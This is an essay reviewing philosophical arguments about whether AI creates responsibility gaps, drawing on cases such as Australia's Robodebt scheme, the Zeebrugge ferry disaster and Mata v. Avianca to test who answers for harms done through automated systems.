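In 2021 the philosopher Daniel Tigard published *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, which disagrees both with pessimists who want to stop building autonomous AI and with optimists who want to bridge the gap, because both assume that a gap exists. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, restates the core of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

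1. When a machine does harm, either some person is responsible for it or nobody is.
2. If some person is responsible, others can hold that person responsible, so nothing is missing.
3. If nobody is responsible, and the machine isn't a fitting target of blame either, then the demand for a culprit is mistaken.
4. A mistaken demand that goes unmet leaves nothing missing.
5. So there is no gap in either case.

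The 2023 paper *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* observes that some people who deny the gap say no responsibility needs to be assigned, while others say ordinary methods succeed in assigning it. Tigard uses both replies, each for a different kind of case.

Matthias could accept most of this. He also thought it would be unfair to blame anyone for certain harms, and he called that result a gap. Tigard describes the same situation but declines to call it a gap. The argument is also entirely about whom to blame. A refused loan applicant isn't mistaken to ask the bank why it relied on its model, even if everyone there turns out to be blameless.

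Tigard's more useful claim is that moral responsibility is a "dynamic and flexible process" which can take in new technology. People can take measures against the designers, programmers or users of a machine that did harm, or they can change how they deal with the machine. In a related paper, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard describes how this works between people. When a careless friend harms someone, that person shows that they are upset, and the friend may apologise and behave differently. Demanding an answer is part of how people work out who is responsible.

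The law gives this claim some support. A Canadian tribunal applied a doctrine that long predates chatbots to hold Air Canada responsible for its chatbot, and California barred a new defense before any defendant had won with it.

*Mele's Digital Zygote*, a reply from November 2025, asks how measures against designers would track the harm a neural network did, given how opaque such networks are. It accepts that debugging a faulty network is sensible, but points out that debugging does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products. A software company might patch its loan model after every complaint and still never have to explain why it sold the model before testing it properly.

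*Find the Gap* (2024) agrees with Tigard that responsibility is a flexible set of social practices. It argues that people constantly hold one another responsible despite gaps in knowledge and control, so such gaps alone can't make responsibility disappear. But it criticizes Tigard for not clearly explaining what justifies these practices. The justification matters because flexible practices can adapt by blaming the wrong person. For example, people could respond to automated loan decisions by blaming whichever loan officer answers the telephone.

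*Find the Gap* bases its own justification on the work of the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who argue that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. By that standard, questioning the manager who chose the cut-off is worthwhile because she may choose more carefully next time. Disciplining the loan officer can teach her little, since she had no choice to make.

### If the machine can't be responsible

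A newer argument starts from what AI systems lack. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, holds that language models trained on human feedback can't be governed by norms. The argument has three main steps:

1. To be governed by norms, a system must treat some acts as forbidden and not merely as costly, and must be able to stop when it is about to commit one.
2. Training on human feedback compresses accuracy, politeness, safety and every other value into a single score, which the model learns to maximise. Any value can then be traded for enough of another.
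3. So the model is an instrument, however sophisticated it is, and can't bear accountability.

Sarma calls the professionals who check such systems "the only component capable of bearing normative accountability". One could infer from this that people keep all the responsibility for what a model does, which would leave no gap.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine's inability to bear responsibility doesn't show that any person is at fault. A falling rock can't bear responsibility either, and sometimes nobody is responsible for the damage it causes. Sparrow also denied that the autonomous aircraft in his example could be responsible, but he concluded that nobody was.

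The proof is also open to doubt. Training a model on a single score doesn't show that the finished model weighs everything against everything else when it runs. Natural selection also works with something like a single measure, reproductive success, and it produced people who treat some acts as forbidden.

Still, Sarma's examples show that responsibility can be assigned to people well or badly. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The responsible party was easy to identify because a lawyer who signs a brief vouches for its contents.

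In a class action against the insurer UnitedHealth, patients allege that it used an algorithm to refuse them care after they left hospital, overriding the doctors who were treating them. According to Sarma, their contracts called for decisions by clinical staff using independent judgment. If the allegation is true, the staff were formally in charge of decisions that they did not really make. Sarma fears that this will become common. Professionals whose employers measure them by how quickly they check a machine's output may stop exercising judgment and merely tick off criteria. They would then still be responsible for the decisions, but no longer in a position to exercise that responsibility.

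People who are plainly responsible for a harm may never answer for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crewman who should have closed the bow doors was asleep, nobody checked the doors, and the designers had fitted no warning lights. The chapter concludes that several people were morally responsible, so there was no responsibility gap, only difficulty in working out who was responsible for what.

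This seems right as philosophy, but it was of little use in court. When British prosecutors charged the ferry company with manslaughter, the judge ordered an acquittal in 1990 because English law at the time required them to prove the guilt of one person senior enough to stand for the whole company, and they could not. Parliament changed the rule in 2007. People were responsible for the deaths, but for 20 years afterwards the law was badly suited to making a large company answer for them.

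### Delegation and the 16 guidelines

People who doubt that the gap is special to AI can point to cases like the ferry, where no computer made a decision. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) similarly examines 16 sets of guidelines on how public bodies should use AI and finds that they address a general problem of handing tasks to technology, not one that comes from the features of recent AI techniques.

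In the ideal case, an official who delegates a task to a computer sets the goal, has good reason to think the computer will serve it, and understands how relying on the computer affects her own beliefs. She then remains fully responsible. The paper describes three ways in which real delegation falls short:

- Several people share the responsibility. A personnel officer uses software to rank job applicants because her managers encourage it, her training was poor and she has no time to read every application herself.
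- Someone else's goals are built into the system, and avoiding it costs too much. A woman joins a social network because all her friends use it, but its designers want to maximise the time she spends looking at a screen.
- The user doesn't understand what the system does. A man on a dating app agrees to an experiment without realising that it will assign him the worst match the app can find.

The personnel officer's case is the clearest example of how an account can fail without anybody lying. Asked why she rejected a candidate, she can truthfully say that the software seemed the fairest method available to her. But the software is unsuited to that post, which she doesn't know, so her honest reason is a bad one. The candidate may be entitled to an explanation from her but not from the managers who told her to use the software.

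None of this requires a neural network. The study is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Its working definition of AI covers any delegation of decisions to computers that could cause these three problems, so it was likely to find that the problem is general. And guidelines record what their writers worried about, which may not be what goes wrong in practice.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019, and its failures are well documented. Its central calculation was a division by 26, and it used no machine learning.

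Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's welfare agency, and their payments fell as their earnings rose. The tax office had only their earnings over longer periods, usually a year. For years, computers had compared the two sets of records and staff had investigated the mismatches, for instance by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the system instead sent each recipient a request to explain the difference online. If recipients didn't reply or no longer had their payslips, which could be several years old, the system spread their annual earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

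Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed no benefits, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She reported everything correctly and owed nothing. The system divided her annual earnings of A$13,000 evenly across the year, which gave A$500 for every fortnight, including those in which she claimed benefits. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system would calculate that the agency had overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all.

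The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled several times in 2017 that averaging didn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, but it kept using averaging. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other recipients never heard of them. The scheme collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken to pay a debt she didn't owe.

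A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, but the proposal sent to Cabinet omitted the warning. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He rejected the findings against him.

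The government repaid the money and settled a class action in 2021 for a further A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the victims' lawyers had used evidence from the Royal Commission to challenge the first settlement. An inquiry found in 2024 that 12 public servants, including two former heads of department, had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Some who still worked for the government faced fines or demotion, but the inquiry could not punish those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It reversed that decision in February 2025, but nobody had been prosecuted by the end of that year.

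So a government can use simple, easily checked arithmetic to do harm on a large scale and still mostly avoid answering for it for years, which supports the claim that the gap isn't special to AI. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) likewise attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to any advanced technology.

But Robodebt differs from the case that worried Matthias. Officials had legal advice in writing that the method was doubtful, so there were people who could fairly be blamed. Accountability failed because officials were unwilling to say what they knew and the tribunal lacked the power to make its rulings count. If a learned model had estimated the debts, perhaps nobody in the department would have known what was wrong with it.

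Such a model would also have made the recipients' position worse. The student can refute the averaging with a single payslip, and once she sees the formula she knows that it was wrong about everyone with irregular work. If a model had rated her as 87% likely to have been overpaid, neither she nor Carney would have had a formula to attack. AI can therefore worsen a problem that it did not create. How much worse it makes the problem depends on whether the agency would otherwise have used a simple rule, and Robodebt suggests that a simple rule may itself do serious harm.

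### Königs on gaps that do no harm

The philosopher Peter Königs allows that responsibility gaps may exist, but doubts that they matter. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, answers the common worry that people who can't be blamed will stop taking care:

1. An engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks is to blame if it injures someone, however autonomous it is. The same is true, even more clearly, of someone who knowingly takes a bad risk or wants the harm to happen.
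2. So a responsibility gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious.
3. Blame, compensation and punishment need to deter only carelessness and malice, and they remain fair responses to both.
4. So a responsibility gap doesn't remove any incentive that society needs.

Königs adds that it may sometimes be fair to make people pay for harm even if they aren't to blame for it, as strict liability does.

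The argument also requires those who believe in the gap to describe conduct that would deserve blame if it led an ordinary machine to do harm, but doesn't deserve it when the machine is autonomous. Königs thinks nobody has described such conduct convincingly.

Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a harmless responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. He reasons that if being able to assign responsibility is good, being unable to assign it must be bad. This is too quick, because Königs defines a gap as a case in which nobody is responsible because the machine was autonomous, and nothing in that definition makes it bad. Königs also says in a note that if the definition required somebody to be a fitting target of blame, he would deny that gaps exist. If Champagne is right about what the words mean, Königs would then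 take Tigard's position, and no one would be worse off.

Champagne has a more substantial objection, that nobody can "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous robot does, so asking engineers to take care is pointless. But few actual systems are autonomous in that sense, and Champagne's own advice is to keep such robots off the market or to demand answers from whoever releases them. A person can be careless in deciding to release one, and Königs's argument requires nothing more. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, one for gaps in knowledge and one for misaligned control. That would at least clarify what Königs and Champagne disagree about.

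The difficulty with the second step of Königs's argument is practical. He says he means the penalties people may justly face, not those they actually face. A developer who expects that nobody will be able to prove carelessness has less reason to be careful, even if a penalty would be just. Königs also sets aside the problem of many hands, where carelessness is often hardest to prove.

Worse, nobody can tell whether a harm belongs to his innocent class until someone has explained how it happened. Robodebt is close to a test case. By the middle of 2021, the victims had been promised refunds and the first settlement was in place. Someone who cared only about compensation could have stopped there. The public learned the full story of the 2014 legal warnings only two years later, through an inquiry with the power to summon witnesses. That explanation then led to more compensation, so the earlier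 payments had been too low.

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, defends a more radical version of the claim that gaps do no harm. Gogoshin argues that blame and punishment are often cruel or unfair, so people shouldn't rush to protect these practices from AI. Their value lies in encouraging people to behave responsibly and to take responsibility for what they do, and machines don't threaten either of these. Gogoshin would rather look at the people and agendas behind AI than at how opaque or hard to control it is. An accountability inquiry can examine those people and agendas without punishing anyone, so the argument counts mainly against punitive accountability.

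### Danaher on gaps that people should welcome

Danaher, who had earlier worried that robots would leave people with nobody to punish, argues in his 2022 paper that some gaps are good. His examples are tragic choices, such as that of a doctor who has two dying patients, aged 80 and 50, and the means to save only one. In steps:

1. In a tragic choice, two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. Whichever patient the doctor saves, she fails the other one.
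2. People cope by pretending that the choice is easy, by handing it to someone else, or by taking responsibility for it. Pretending hides the truth, handing it over moves the distress to another person, and taking responsibility exposes the doctor to guilt and unfair blame.
3. A machine feels no distress, so handing the choice to a machine spares everyone that burden.
4. It does so only if others don't then trace the blame back to the doctor or the hospital.
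5. So it is sometimes better to leave the responsibility gap open.

He mentions Facebook content moderators, who look at traumatising material so that others don't have to. The law professor Rebecca Crootof, reviewing the paper for Jotwell, suggests that software could spare them this if it did the job equally well. She calls his argument counterintuitive and expects to keep arguing for closing such gaps, though with more nuance.

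Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices, and to machines that have proved reliable and that take account of the competing obligations. He also requires that people debate openly whether to delegate before they do so, and that they not delegate so much that they lose the habit of making moral choices. If something goes badly wrong, an insurance fund could compensate the victims without anyone being liable.

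The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a choice doesn't reduce one's responsibility for it. If a hospital's managers let a machine divide the budget among treatments, they remain as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field and ask an arbitrator to decide. He argues that the farmers may be right to choose the arbitrator even if the division turns out badly, and that they are not to blame for the division.

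Danaher's comparison supports his critics more than he allows, because the farmers can ask the arbitrator why she drew the line where she did. He suggests that it may sometimes be better for a machine to hide how it weighs competing claims, because an explicit formula forces people to face the tragedy. But the family of the patient who died might accept that no choice was right and still ask whether the hospital counted his disability against him, which nobody could check if the weighting were hidden.

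Setting up an insurance fund wouldn't answer that question either. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the subject, notes that gaps can make apologies and explanations, as well as compensation, hard to get. A fund can't apologise, because an apology requires someone who accepts that they had a part in what happened. When Morrison apologised in Parliament in June 2020 for any hurt or harm that Robodebt had caused, many recipients still didn't know what he was apologising for.

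Hidden choices also give power to whoever makes them. Danaher discusses the charge of "agency laundering", in which an organisation uses a machine to obscure its own part in a harm. When Facebook's advertising system helped advertisers to reach antisemites, the company promised changes but pointed to the complexity of its algorithms, though it had built them and profited from the advertisements. Danaher says that where a choice is truly tragic, there is no responsibility worth laundering, and that in other cases people should guard against such excuses. It therefore matters a great deal who decides that a choice is tragic. A government that wants to cut benefits could easily describe the cuts as a tragic choice, and the people who lose money need somewhere to dispute that description.

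*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, the study of the 16 guidelines, offers an argument that holds even if the machine chooses well. In its example, a company sells decision-making software to a government. The company's chief executive has wiser principles than the ministers do and builds them into the software, and the public is better off. Nobody has suffered, so there is nothing to compensate or deter. But the citizens are now subject to the principles of someone they didn't elect and can't question. The paper argues that having a government that answers to the governed is part of governing oneself, and that good results don't make up for losing it. The argument is strongest for public bodies, because a private hospital or bank doesn't govern anyone in quite that sense.

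### Treating one gap as the whole problem

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four kinds and argue that most other scholars see only part of the problem. They wrote this in 2021, before Königs and Danaher published the papers discussed here, but the criticism also applies to some of the later work.

| Position | What its supporters say | What they tend to overlook |
|---|---|---|
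| Fatalism | Learning machines make blame impossible, and nothing can be done about it short of giving them up | People can still explain what they did, and can act beforehand to prevent harm |
| Deflationism | The problem is old or imaginary, and existing rules are enough | Who decides which risks are acceptable, and whether engineers answer to the public for them |
| Technical solutionism | Explainable AI will close the gap | Complicated organisations, and people who lack the training or power to use an explanation |
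| Legal solutionism | New liability rules will close the gap | Explanations, and careless conduct that hasn't yet caused provable harm |

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous weapons to bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept blameless failures from AI too, if its failure rate is as low as is technologically feasible and no one bears an unfair share of the risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that this leaves engineers to decide what is feasible. They point to medical negligence, where courts used to rely entirely on doctors to say what good practice was, but have moved away from that because professional opinion can protect the profession's interests.

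They argue that explainable AI is neither enough nor always necessary. An explanation that a few experts produce months after a crash doesn't help the driver who had to react in time. Like Kroll, they think people can answer for deciding to use a system that nobody can explain. On liability, they point out that a rich company may simply pay, and that public shaming or political pressure sometimes influences it more.

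The charge fits Königs fairly well. He treats responsibility as a question of who can justly be blamed, and most of what he leaves out concerns explanation. The charge is less fair to Tigard, whose work on demanding answers is about the kind of exchange that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want to protect. Danaher can hardly have overlooked their four gaps, since he cites them and still thinks some of them should stay open.

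Their own proposal is "meaningful human control". A system should respond to the reasons of the people it ought to serve, and it should be possible to trace its actions to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Robodebt would have failed the first condition because it ignored whether a person had earned anything in the fortnight in question. Whether it met the second is harder to judge. Several officials understood the system well enough to know that it was probably unlawful, but this kind of control did not help the recipients while those officials kept quiet.
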